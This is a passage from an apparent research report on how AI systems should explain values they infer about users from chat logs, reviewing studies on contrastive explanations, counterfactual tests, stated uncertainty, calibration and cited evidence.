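People who had seen contrasts with predicted foils scored eight percentage points higher afterwards than people who had seen one-sided explanations, a difference of 0.4 of a question out of five. This difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The advantage over random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the character in some respect, so their random foils weren't very bad.

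The gain in skill came without a significant loss of accuracy. With the AI's help, participants answered 56% of questions correctly when given predicted foils and 58% when given one-sided explanations. Without AI, they answered 31% correctly.

However, contrasts didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 questions, and participants who saw predicted foils followed it on 58% of those, the same rate as with one-sided explanations. This result matters more for inferred values, because the friction is supposed to make people reject wrong inferences. Just as participants learned more about exercise, someone who reads many contrasts between face and private shame might get better at telling them apart in herself. But that would come too late to help her reject the wrong inference she is already looking at.

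Participants who saw a contrastive explanation before deciding also reported as much autonomy as people who had no AI. They reported more autonomy than people who read one-sided explanations, but followed wrong advice about as often. An evaluator who asks users whether they felt free to disagree could therefore conclude that a contrastive explanation works when it doesn't.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit varied with actively open-minded thinking, a tendency to weigh new evidence against one's own beliefs. With predicted foils, people who scored high on this trait answered 52% of the final questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The people most likely to accept an inference without question may therefore gain the least from reading a contrast.

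### A weak foil makes a wrong inference look better

One reason people kept following bad advice may be the experiment's design. Whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was also wrong, and worse than the AI's choice. Participants compared two bad answers and often took the better one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this as the likely explanation and leave open what would happen if the foil were better than the AI's choice.

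An earlier experiment on fact-checking supports the same conclusion. According to Buçinca and colleagues' summary, Si and colleagues (2023) showed people reasons why a claim might be true alongside reasons why it might be false, and this reduced their reliance on a language model's wrong verdicts. Because a claim could only be true or false, the alternative to a wrong verdict was always right, so part of the text argued for the correct answer. With seven exercises or 19 values to choose from, the alternative can be wrong too. Si's explanations also made a case for each side, whereas Buçinca's always ended by recommending the AI's choice. Either difference could account for the better result.

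Some invented numbers show how much the foil can matter. Suppose a careful reader of P10's chats thinks there is a 60% chance that her embarrassment is private, a 30% chance that she guards her public image and a 10% chance that she is simply modest. An explanation of why the system chose public image rather than modesty looks strong, because public image has 75% of the probability those two readings share (30 out of 40). Compared with private embarrassment, it has only 33% (30 out of 90). Both comparisons are accurate, but a user who sees only the first will be far too confident in an inference that is probably wrong.

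Designers can guard against this by ranking all the candidate readings before writing the explanation and using the strongest rival as the foil. They can also require the explanation to state what the foil accounts for better, as Buçinca and colleagues did with resistance training and muscle. If the foil has nothing in its favour, the system may have picked a straw man. An option to reject both readings would also help, since a user who sees only two may assume that one is right.

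Using the person's own answer as the foil ensures that the foil is relevant, but it may also make people more likely to accept bad advice. In one of Buçinca's conditions, participants answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. Earlier research had found that people who commit to an answer first are less likely to follow bad advice, but these participants followed it 59% of the time. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive. These participants also felt less competent and less free than those who saw a contrast before deciding. Explaining to P10 why she deserves a 6 and not her own 3 could have the same effect. It would be safer for the system to present the case for her 3 as carefully as the case for its 6, and let her decide.

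### A foil the user never considered

A foil can also influence people just by being on the screen. Buçinca and colleagues found that when participants rejected the AI's exercise, those who had seen a foil were much more likely to choose the foil exercise than those who had read one-sided explanations. The effect was about as strong for random foils as for predicted ones.

With values, there is no ground truth for checking whether a switch to the foil was an improvement. Suppose P10 had never thought of her embarrassment as private until an explanation raised the possibility. She might accept it because she recognises it as true of her, or equally because it was the only alternative offered. Both would look like successful contestation in a log of her clicks.

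An evaluator can test whether the foil is influencing users' answers by varying it. Suppose half the users who receive a given inference see one plausible rival value and the other half see a different one. If those who reject the inference mostly adopt whichever rival they saw, the foil is influencing their answers. If their choices are distributed the same way in both groups, or they write in a value of their own, they are more likely to be drawing on what they know about themselves.

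An unfamiliar foil can also make an explanation answer the wrong question, as when the person who asked about the air conditioning was told that Elizabeth was hot. A user who wonders why the system inferred that she cares about her image at all gains little from learning why it chose image over wealth.

### People don't always prefer contrasts

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, found that whether people find contrastive explanations the most natural depends on the situation. Miller's survey had led many designers to expect that people would. In the study, 698 people in the United States each imagined one of six situations, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six styles of explanation. One style listed all the causes. Others compared the person with someone who had got the opposite outcome, with their own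 past or with a hypothetical version of themselves.

People rated the complete list highest overall, including for trust and ease of understanding, although they found it harder to pick out what mattered in it. Contrasts did well in some cases. People who imagined being refused a loan preferred a comparison with a successful applicant, or a statement of what would have got the loan approved. For a predicted late arrival by car, people rated a comparison with the user's normal journey about as highly as the complete list. The paper's discussion section describes contrasts as less effective in time-sensitive and win-or-lose situations, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

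People also disagreed about comparisons in their written comments. Fourteen said they disliked being compared with others, while 17 liked being compared with people who were typical or similar to them. Some objected to any use of their age, gender or marital status and raised the issue of profiling. This is a reason to be careful when explaining inferred values with foils such as "most people your age would answer 3". Contrasting two readings of the user's own messages avoids comparing them with anyone else.

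Ahn and Alikhani measured which explanations people liked, not whether people judged anything correctly. Participants evaluated descriptions of imaginary decisions in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. Many of their comments praised explanations for mentioning a factor the commenter already believed was important. People could approve of an explanation of an inferred value for the same reason, because it matches what they already think of themselves. The ranking can help a designer predict which explanations users will read willingly, but it provides little evidence about which ones will help them catch a mistake.

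A more recent experiment measured participants' learning as well as their opinions. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) gave 85 participants at European universities two tasks, understanding an academic concept and solving a logic puzzle. Some used a standard chatbot, and others used one of three versions that added friction. The contrastive version was based on interviews in which students said that wrong answers or rival approaches would make them stop and think. The other two offered hints, or explanations in the voice of the student's future self.

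People who used the standard chatbot felt that they understood a lot, but they learned the least. Among the alternatives, hints produced the largest gains in learning, and the future-self explanations brought people's sense of their understanding closest to their actual understanding, so the contrastive version was not the best on either of the study's main measures. One student said in an interview that an answer she knew to be wrong would keep her thinking. This suggests that the contrastive method works best for people who can already tell which answer is wrong, and people reading about their own values often can't.

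### Testing what would have changed the model's answer

A contrastive reason should include what would have changed the inference, and the easiest way to get this is to ask the model. Its answer is a self-generated counterfactual, the model's own statement of how a different input would have changed its output. For example, a model might write that it would have given P10 a 3 if she had never mentioned disappointing people. The model wrote this without running the altered chats, so it may be only a plausible guess, even though it sounds like a report of how the model works.

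The designer can easily check this kind of claim by removing the messages about disappointing people and running the inference again to see whether the score falls to 3. If it stays at 6, the explanation was false.

*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) automates this kind of test. Its method, CELL, searches for a small change to a prompt that makes a language model respond differently. CELL only needs to send the model prompts and read the replies. In one example, a model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. When the question mentioned only conservatism, the model gave the opposite answer.

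The researchers state the problem as follows:

minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here x₀ is the original prompt, x is an edited version and LLM(x) is the model's response to it. The function f counts the edits, and g measures how much the response changed in a way that matters to the user. The threshold δ sets how big that change must be. For ordinary text, g might estimate whether the new response contradicts the old one. For P10's item, g could be the drop in the score, with δ set at 3, the distance between the model's 6 and her own answer.

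The simpler of the two versions of the method works through the prompt piece by piece:

1. Split the prompt into pieces, such as words or phrases.
2. Replace each piece in turn with new text from a second model, which fills the gap with something that fits.
3. Send each edited prompt to the model and score the change in its response.
4. If no edit passes the threshold, keep the one that changed the response most and repeat with the remaining pieces.

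With n pieces, this takes up to n(n + 1)/2 queries. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study sent an average of 159 messages, so treating each message as one piece would take 159 queries for the first round and up to 12,720 for the full search. The second version of CELL therefore limits the number of queries. It starts some searches from the original prompt and others from edits it has already tried, then uses more of its queries around the edits that changed the response most.

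Luss and colleagues compared CELL with a baseline in which they gave a model a prompt and the response to it, and asked it to change the prompt as little as possible so that the new response would contradict the old one. They then ran the edited prompts and report that CELL's edits led to far more contradictions. This suggests that models often misjudge what would change a response, although the evidence comes from moral questions and news summaries. In some of the tests, a smaller model wrote edits for a larger one, so those results don't show a model misjudging its own responses.

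The method needs some adjustments when applied to inferred values. A language model may score the same chats differently on different runs, so the designer should first run the unedited chats several times. If P10's score already varies between 5 and 6, a drop from 6 to 5 after an edit is not evidence that the edit caused it. Deleting whole messages is also safer than filling gaps with generated text, since the second model could add things P10 would never have written.

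The outcome of such a test describes the system rather than the person. If the score drops to 3 when the remark about being embarrassed to exist is removed, the inference depended on a remark that doesn't distinguish public image from private embarrassment. The designer should then withdraw the inference or lower the score, because an explanation that cites the fear of seeming boring would give P10 a better reason than the one that produced her score. If no small deletion changes the score, the inference depends on many messages, and the explanation shouldn't name a single remark as decisive.

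## Stating how uncertain the inference is

A contrastive explanation can show P10 why the system chose one reading over another, but not how likely that reading is to be wrong. Yun and colleagues put a percentage beside each inference to show this, and P10's was 95%. A percentage doesn't give the reason for the doubt, which someone who wants to object needs more than the number.

### Four reasons for doubt

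An inference about a user's value can be uncertain because the chats contain too little evidence, the evidence conflicts, it is unclear what the user's words imply about the value, or the value varies with the situation. The user can respond differently to each of these reasons.

| Reason for doubt | What the system could tell the user | Objection it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | "You have never talked about national security." | "I haven't, but it decides my vote." |
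| Conflicting evidence | "You liked the pay in finance but let the application lapse." | "I disliked the tests, not the money." |
| Unclear meaning | "Feeling embarrassed may not mean that you guard your public image." | "It's private. I don't mind what people think." |
| Varies by situation | "You avoid upsetting people at work but not at home." | "That's only until my probation ends." |

The finance example comes from a message in Yun and colleagues' study. The writer enjoyed work on sustainability but had a referral for a job in quantitative finance. The money was good and could also help the environment, but preparing for the tests was no fun, and the places had gone by the time the writer stopped procrastinating. A model could cite this message as evidence for or against the claim that being wealthy matters to this person.

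More conversation will usually help when the system has little evidence about a person's values. It helps less when the system is unsure what the person's remarks mean. Further remarks about embarrassment, for example, would leave their meaning just as unclear, so the system would do better to ask the person what they mean.

Variation by situation is the oddest of these, since values are meant to hold across situations. A claim that is true of someone only at work may describe a demand of the job rather than a value. Yun and colleagues warn that a profile can present a passing state, such as P16's exam stress, as a permanent trait. Similarly, P7 said that if she kept talking about her job, any impression of her would rest on the job, which is only part of her life.

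A figure of 50% could reflect any of these doubts. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people checked a language model's answers to medical questions. Several complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at its uncertainty values, which made the values hard to use. Some researchers now give the reason for the uncertainty along with the figure, as Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did for fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*.

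### When no score is better than a low score

The system gave P6 a 2 on national security because he hadn't discussed it in his chats, but on the questionnaire a 2 means "not like me". "Not discussed, so no score" would describe only his chats. He could confirm that at once and add what was missing, without having to answer an argument against the 5 he gave himself.

Declining to answer in this way is called abstention. The scoring prompt that Yun and colleagues published calls for a score on every item, with no option to abstain. P13 noticed a similar default in the map of topics. He said that for subjects he had never talked about, the system ranked technology and maths higher and everything else lower.

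False low scores also distort the rest of a profile, because centring subtracts the average of all 57 items from each value's score. Suppose the chats contain no evidence on three values, which account for nine items, and the model's scores on the other 48 items average 4.2. If the model fills the gaps with 2s, the overall average drops to 3.85, so a value with a mean of 4.0 gets a centred score of +0.15 and looks like one of the person's priorities. If the model leaves the nine items blank, the average remains 4.2 and the same value scores −0.20.

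Silence is sometimes informative, as in the example about devoted friends, so a system needn't abstain every time a topic is missing. For the remaining cases a designer can derive a cut-off from the costs. Let *b* be the benefit to the user of seeing a correct inference, *c* the harm of seeing a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the inference is correct. Showing it is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c)

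If a wrong inference does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stay silent below 75%.

A model that abstains when it is uncertain can also withhold many correct answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its valid answers. That example concerns factual questions, where abstaining leaves the person without an answer. A value profile can still be useful with blanks, and one that covers eight values well may be more useful than one that covers 19 badly. But blanks could also tempt a company to have its chatbot probe users for the missing answers, and 17 of Yun and colleagues' 20 participants were already worried about companies building value profiles.

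### Where the percentage comes from

The easiest way to estimate how uncertain an inference is is to have the model state its confidence, as Yun and colleagues did. Their prompt didn't specify what the confidence level should refer to. Confidence in an answer of 6 could mean confidence that the person would choose exactly 6, or something close to it. The output format also put the confidence level before the evidence, although the model could reason before writing either.

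*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people often use round numbers, such as multiples of five, as approximations, and that a number from a machine can imply precision it doesn't have. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research showing that asking a model for its confidence works less well than calculating it from the model's internal probabilities. Prompts that have the model reason about each step work better than simply asking for a rating.

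Training can also bring a model's stated uncertainty closer to its actual uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compared models trained to hedge in words with one trained to give a number, on three sets of factual questions. On a measure of how well stated and actual uncertainty matched, the models that used words scored between 0.73 and 0.78, and the one that used numbers scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The scores were close, so a designer can choose between words and numbers mainly based on which users understand better.

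A model's confidence can also be estimated from its internal token probabilities. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next one. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to one. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

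A questionnaire item with six possible scores works like a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model's probabilities are 10% for a 3, 15% for a 4, 40% for a 5 and 35% for a 6. The system should report 40% confidence that the person's answer is exactly 5, or 90% confidence that it is within a point of 5. The designer should read these probabilities before the model writes anything in the user's voice, because once it has written "yeah, that's so me", a 6 is almost bound to follow, whatever the chats contain. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities.

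Repeated runs need no such access. The designer scores the same item ten times and counts how often the result is the same, but this measures only stability, and a stable answer can be wrong. A model that treats silence as indifference may give P6 a 2 all ten times. Deleting messages, as in the test of contrastive reasons, is more informative. If P1's wealth score rises sharply when the mention of the kebab is deleted, there is little evidence for the score, and the system can tell him so. The designer can also check the result by running a second model on the same chats, since it doesn't share all of the first model's tendencies.

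*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reviews how well confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For realistic factual questions, AUCs were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 across methods, models and tasks. No comparable range exists for a system's confidence in the values it infers about people.

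The fourth source is the record of how past users answered. Yun and colleagues recommend regular calibration against people's own reports, separately for each value. In their study, the model came within a point of the participant's answer 51% of the time for face and 79% of the time for achievement, so a system with that record would have shown P10 about 51% instead of 95%. But with about 60 answers per value, the true rate for face could easily be anywhere from 38% to 64%, and the range is probably wider because the answers come from only 20 people. Correcting by value also gives every user the same figure for a given value, regardless of how strong the evidence in their chats is.

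### Scoring stated confidence against the results

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of claims made at that confidence that prove correct. If a system makes 20 inferences at 95% confidence and 12 are right, its accuracy is 60%, which is 35 percentage points below its stated confidence. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, because if the inferences were independent and each had a 95% chance of being right, eight or more errors would occur about three times in a million.

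The Brier score measures the same problem inference by inference. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of inferences, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the inference was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system that always states 50% gets 0.25. At 95%, each right inference adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025:

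(12 × 0.0025 + 8 × 0.9025) / 20 = 0.3625

If the system had stated 60% each time, its score would have been (12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.24. That is much better than 0.3625 but only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%.

A uniform 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show the user which eight inferences to dispute. If the system instead states ten of the same 20 inferences at 90%, of which nine are right, and the other ten at 30%, of which three are right, it is still perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score falls to 0.15. The AUC, with ties counted as half, is 0.81, which is towards the upper end of what *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reports for factual questions. If the system then abstains on everything below 75%, the user sees nine right inferences and one wrong one, but doesn't see the other three right ones.

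### Deciding what counts as right

These calculations require marking each inference right or wrong, and for values the only standard is what people report about themselves. The designer has to decide how closely an inference must match a person's own answer to count as right. If the model in Yun and colleagues' study had given every inference 95% confidence, that would have been 65 percentage points too high counting only exact matches as right, or 31 counting any answer within one point.

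More importantly, the comparison should use answers that people gave before they saw the inference. If the system asks users to judge an inference after they have read the explanation, it will count P6's change of mind as a success. A system that persuaded everyone to accept its conclusions could then state 100% confidence and look perfectly calibrated.

People's questionnaire answers vary too. P18 said that he smooths off his own edges in surveys, whereas in conversation the nuance matters most. Having some users repeat the questionnaire a few weeks later would show how consistent their answers are. If their second answer falls within a point of the first 85% of the time, the questionnaire can't confirm a claim that the system's inferences are accurate to within a point 95% of the time.

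For some values the participants' answers barely hang together. Cronbach's alpha, the usual coefficient for this, compares the spread of people's total scores with the spread of their answers to the single items:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

The survey measures each value with three items. The alpha for participants' own answers was only 0.18 for self-direction in thought and 0.29 for tolerance, so for those values a mismatch with the survey is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

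Alpha can also expose a problem with a model when nobody knows the right answers. On the three items about wealth, the model's alpha was −0.12, compared with 0.60 for the participants. If the items vary equally, the average correlation between them was about −0.04 for the model and about 0.33 for the participants.

The model may have been right to treat the items as separate matters, since some people want the security of money without the display. But then the average of the three items has no clear meaning, and a confident statement about "wealth" based on it is wrong. Either way, the answers were too inconsistent to measure one value, and a system could detect this and withhold the score. Passing this check wouldn't show that a score is correct, because consistent answers can still be wrong, as many were for "face".

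### What readers make of hedges and percentages

The experiments on displaying uncertainty described here all concern factual questions. Steyvers and colleagues studied 301 people in the United States and used three models that are now several generations old. In the first part, participants read a model's ordinary explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The table compares how well participants' estimates and the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

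| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations left people only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the model's probabilities contained useful information. In the second part, the researchers had the models write explanations in three lengths that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the answer when the opening expressed more certainty. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, also inspired more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than a nine-word statement with no reasons, but the extra text didn't help people judge which answers were right. The paragraph that P10 read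 about her fear of shame was about 130 words, longer than the typical long explanation in this study.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this simulation, people's confidence tracked accuracy better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the expertise to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

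*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same obstacle in earlier research by Zhang and colleagues, where users struggled with the very cases in which the AI had low confidence. Inferred values are a more hopeful case, because a user knows much about her life that never came up in the chats. Telling her that an inference is uncertain could prompt her to use that knowledge, though nobody has tested whether it does.

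Wording matters as well as the level of confidence. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report an experiment, with its analysis planned in advance, in which 404 people answered medical questions with a language model's help. When the model hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people trusted and agreed with it less, and their own answers were more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to people following fewer of the model's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

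A first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure" wouldn't work in an interface like Yun and colleagues', where the model writes as the participant. In P10's rationale, it would sound like her doubt about herself. The rationale would have to address her as "you" for the hedge to express the system's uncertainty.

Small differences between phrases can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer according to the phrase that introduced it:

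- "I'm not sure, maybe it's": 4%
- "I'm pretty sure it's": 52%
- "I'm fairly sure it's": 68%
- "I am certain it's": 96%

The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is 16 points, which few designers would expect. Percentages avoid that ambiguity, and *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research from before language models in which percentages improved people's performance and brought their trust closer in line with accuracy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* says that speakers tend to prefer words and listeners numbers, but that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. The best format for a chatbot was still an open question in October 2026, when *When Should I Trust This?* compared percentages, category labels and sentences. Until there is a clear answer, a designer can show a percentage and words together, for example "about 60%, so treat this as a guess".

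### When a statement of uncertainty backfires

A high confidence figure can discourage people from raising a correct objection. P10 disagreed despite the 95% figure, but she had a firm view of her own. Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure an answer sounded independently of whether it was right, and "I am sure" still raised people's confidence in the answer. Designers who can't show that a system's 95% figure is accurate should leave it out.

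Hedging every inference fails in another way. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without making them more accurate. Hypothetically, suppose users accept 80% of the 20 inferences in the earlier example, whether right or wrong. Since 12 are right, users on average accept 9.6 right inferences and reject 1.6 wrong ones, for 11.2 correct decisions. If adding the same hedge to every inference lowers acceptance to 60%, they make only 10.4 correct decisions, because the additional rejections include 2.4 right inferences and 1.6 wrong ones.

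If the system instead hedges only the ten inferences it would give 30% confidence, and users accept 90% of the unhedged inferences and 30% of the hedged ones, they make 14 correct decisions. Users also have no reason to keep reading a warning that never changes. They may stop noticing it, as people may stop noticing other microboundaries, but a designer would have to measure this over weeks.

Uncertainty signals can lower trust even in correct output. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several interventions on people using a language model's advice for tasks that included questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. It concludes that uncertainty signals can make the model seem less accurate and less useful, and turn people against its advice in general. On the LSAT questions, a disclaimer about relying on the model was the only intervention after which people gained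 less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice.

Attaching the doubt to a particular step of the inference can limit the damage. *U-Lens* (2026) lists choices that designers have studied, including which part of the text a cue covers, how strong it is, and the perspective it is voiced from. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, some participants used cues on single words to decide what to check. For P10, the system could state without hedging that she wrote about disappointing people, and express doubt only about what this implies about her public image.

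A system can also convey uncertainty by showing how accurate its past inferences were. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that feedback about an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. A line such as "12 of the last 20 inferences like this matched what people had told us beforehand" gives a user a reason to doubt an inference without relying on the model's own stated confidence. However, a user who has just caught two mistakes may reject the next inference regardless of the record.

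## Showing the passages behind an inference and checking that it rests on them

P10 can use a percentage to judge how far to doubt an inference, but to dispute it she has to know what it is based on. The system can show her by quoting her own messages, but a quotation covers only part of how the model gets from what someone wrote to a score. The table breaks down this process for P1, whose remark about a cheap kebab the model took as evidence that being wealthy doesn't matter to him.

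| Step | In P1's case | What he can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Message | His lunch was cheap but good | Did I write that? |
| Observation | He was pleased to spend little on lunch | Is that what I meant? |
| Inferred value | Being wealthy isn't important to him | Does that follow? |
| Score | 2 out of 6 | Why not 3 or 4? |

A snippet lets P1 settle the first two questions, because he knows what he wrote and how he meant it. It doesn't help with the other two, for which he needs to know why the system inferred this value rather than another and what would have led to a score of 3.

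Confirming a snippet proves little about the inference drawn from it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the observation is right 95% of the time, a right observation leads to the right value 60% of the time, and a right value gets a score within one point 75% of the time. All three steps are then right for 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 43% of inferences. If a user reads the snippet and confirms the observation, the figure rises only to 45%. She may feel that she has checked the whole inference, but she has checked only the observation, which was the step least likely to be wrong.

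Snippets are more useful for refuting an inference. P19 could look at his exchanges with the chatbot and say that he had been playing, which undermines both the observation and the desire for control inferred from it. P10 couldn't dispute the observation this way, because she had written the remark about being embarrassed to exist, and the mistake was in what the system inferred from it.

### Evidence that is one click away

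Warren and colleagues gave people both evidence and explanations and recorded which they used. The 208 participants, recruited online from six English-speaking countries, judged eight factual claims from fact-checking websites with help from a mid-sized language model. For each claim, the screen showed the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two boxes that participants could open to see the documents behind the verdict.

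Everyone could open the documents, but the accompanying text differed between three groups. One group read a verdict explanation, which described the parts of the documents that supported the verdict. Another read an uncertainty explanation, which listed phrases that agreed or conflicted with the claim and showed whether each raised or lowered the model's certainty. The third group read text that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

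Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's prediction or call for more research. In early trials, the researchers asked only whether each claim was true, and people read the documents and ignored the model. The model was wrong on half of the claims.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | Percentage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
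| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Reported using the documents, per decision | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Reported using the explanation, per decision | 61% | 59% | 34% |

The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference to how often people used the predictions. The paper's main results don't include a separate accuracy score. If using a right prediction and holding back from a wrong one both count as good decisions, all three groups made good decisions 68% to 70% of the time. This measure overstates how well cautious people judge predictions, since someone who always called for more research would score 50% without reading anything.

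Warren and colleagues conclude that participants found the documents the most useful source of information. They base this on what participants said they had used for each decision: the documents 68% of the time, the explanation 52%, the verdict 41%, the model's certainty 31% and their own knowledge 20%. Participants rated the usefulness of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 7, but they didn't rate the documents.

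Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents protected people from wrong predictions. Sun (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this experiment, adds that easy access to the documents may have made up for weaknesses in both kinds of explanation and so hidden differences between the two.

The results on trust are also hard to interpret. Participants who trusted the system less reported using the documents more, which makes sense. But trust was associated with using more of the predictions across all participants, and with using fewer within each of the three groups. That reversal is hard to explain because participants were randomly assigned to the groups.

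The researchers had left out the publishers' names, and participants tried to judge a document's reliability from its style. Some trusted a document more when it contained statistics. Unlike these participants, a user reading her own messages at least knows who wrote the text.

### Links that most people never open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations from those of sources. They gave 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no style factual questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional model called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither. Half of the answers were wrong, and the last column of the table also assumes that half the model's answers are wrong.

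| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participant correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer.

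Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the system is right. If *p* is the share of right answers, the two formats do equally well when

73.4p + 31.8(1 − p) = 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

which gives *p* = 57%. Below that, people do better with sources alone. The model in Yun and colleagues' study falls below that line if only exact matches count as right, and above it if answers within a point do. Nobody should carry the 57% over from trivia questions to values, but a designer can run the same calculation on data from a pilot.

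Participants opened at least one source in 26% of the tasks that offered any, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. More careful participants may have been the ones who clicked, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. The presence of links also raised people's confidence. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people who agreed or disagreed with it rated their confidence at 4.9 out of 7 when there were no links and 5.4 when there were.

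Unplanned contradictions in the explanations helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

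Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested citations that were unrelated to the answer. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Replies had zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw citations taken from other people's questions. They report that even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more.

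Participants only had to hover over a citation's number to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 replies with citations (9.8%). They trusted replies whose random citations they had checked no more than replies without citations, with average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73. Checking may have shown them that the citations were irrelevant, or sceptical people may have been more likely to check. Either way, irrelevant citations could impress people mainly because so few checked them. The experiment measured trust, not whether participants judged the replies correctly.

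The studies differ widely in how often people looked:

| Study | What people had to do | How often they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hover over a number | 9.8% of replies with citations |
| Kim and colleagues | Follow a link | 26% of tasks with sources |
| Warren and colleagues | Open a box on the same page | 64% of people opened both documents for every claim |

These figures count different things, so they can't be compared directly. Warren and colleagues suggest that people opened more documents in their study because the documents were on the same page, the explanations referred to them, and fact-checking felt more serious. Being watched may also make people check more. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud on a video call and checked sources 64% of the time.

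This suggests that a value profile should show the supporting passage in plain view beside the claim. Making the passage harder to reach would mostly discourage people from checking it. A long explanation can also discourage checking. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of the people who got no long explanation opened every document, compared with a little over half of those who got one.

### Choosing the passages

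A short quotation can misrepresent its source. One claim in that experiment was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. The claim came from a cropped quotation. The full text said that a badly placed windmill might never produce that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

Messages to a chatbot are just as easy to crop. If the message about the job in quantitative finance is cut off after it mentions the good money, it suggests that the writer values wealth. With the next clause, which says the money could help the environment, it suggests that the writer values nature. Once the lapsed application is included, it is hard to tell which matters to the writer. It is safest to show the whole message, with its date and whatever the chatbot had just asked, since people answer leading questions differently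 from open ones. If the message is long, the system can highlight the phrase it relied on and leave the rest visible.

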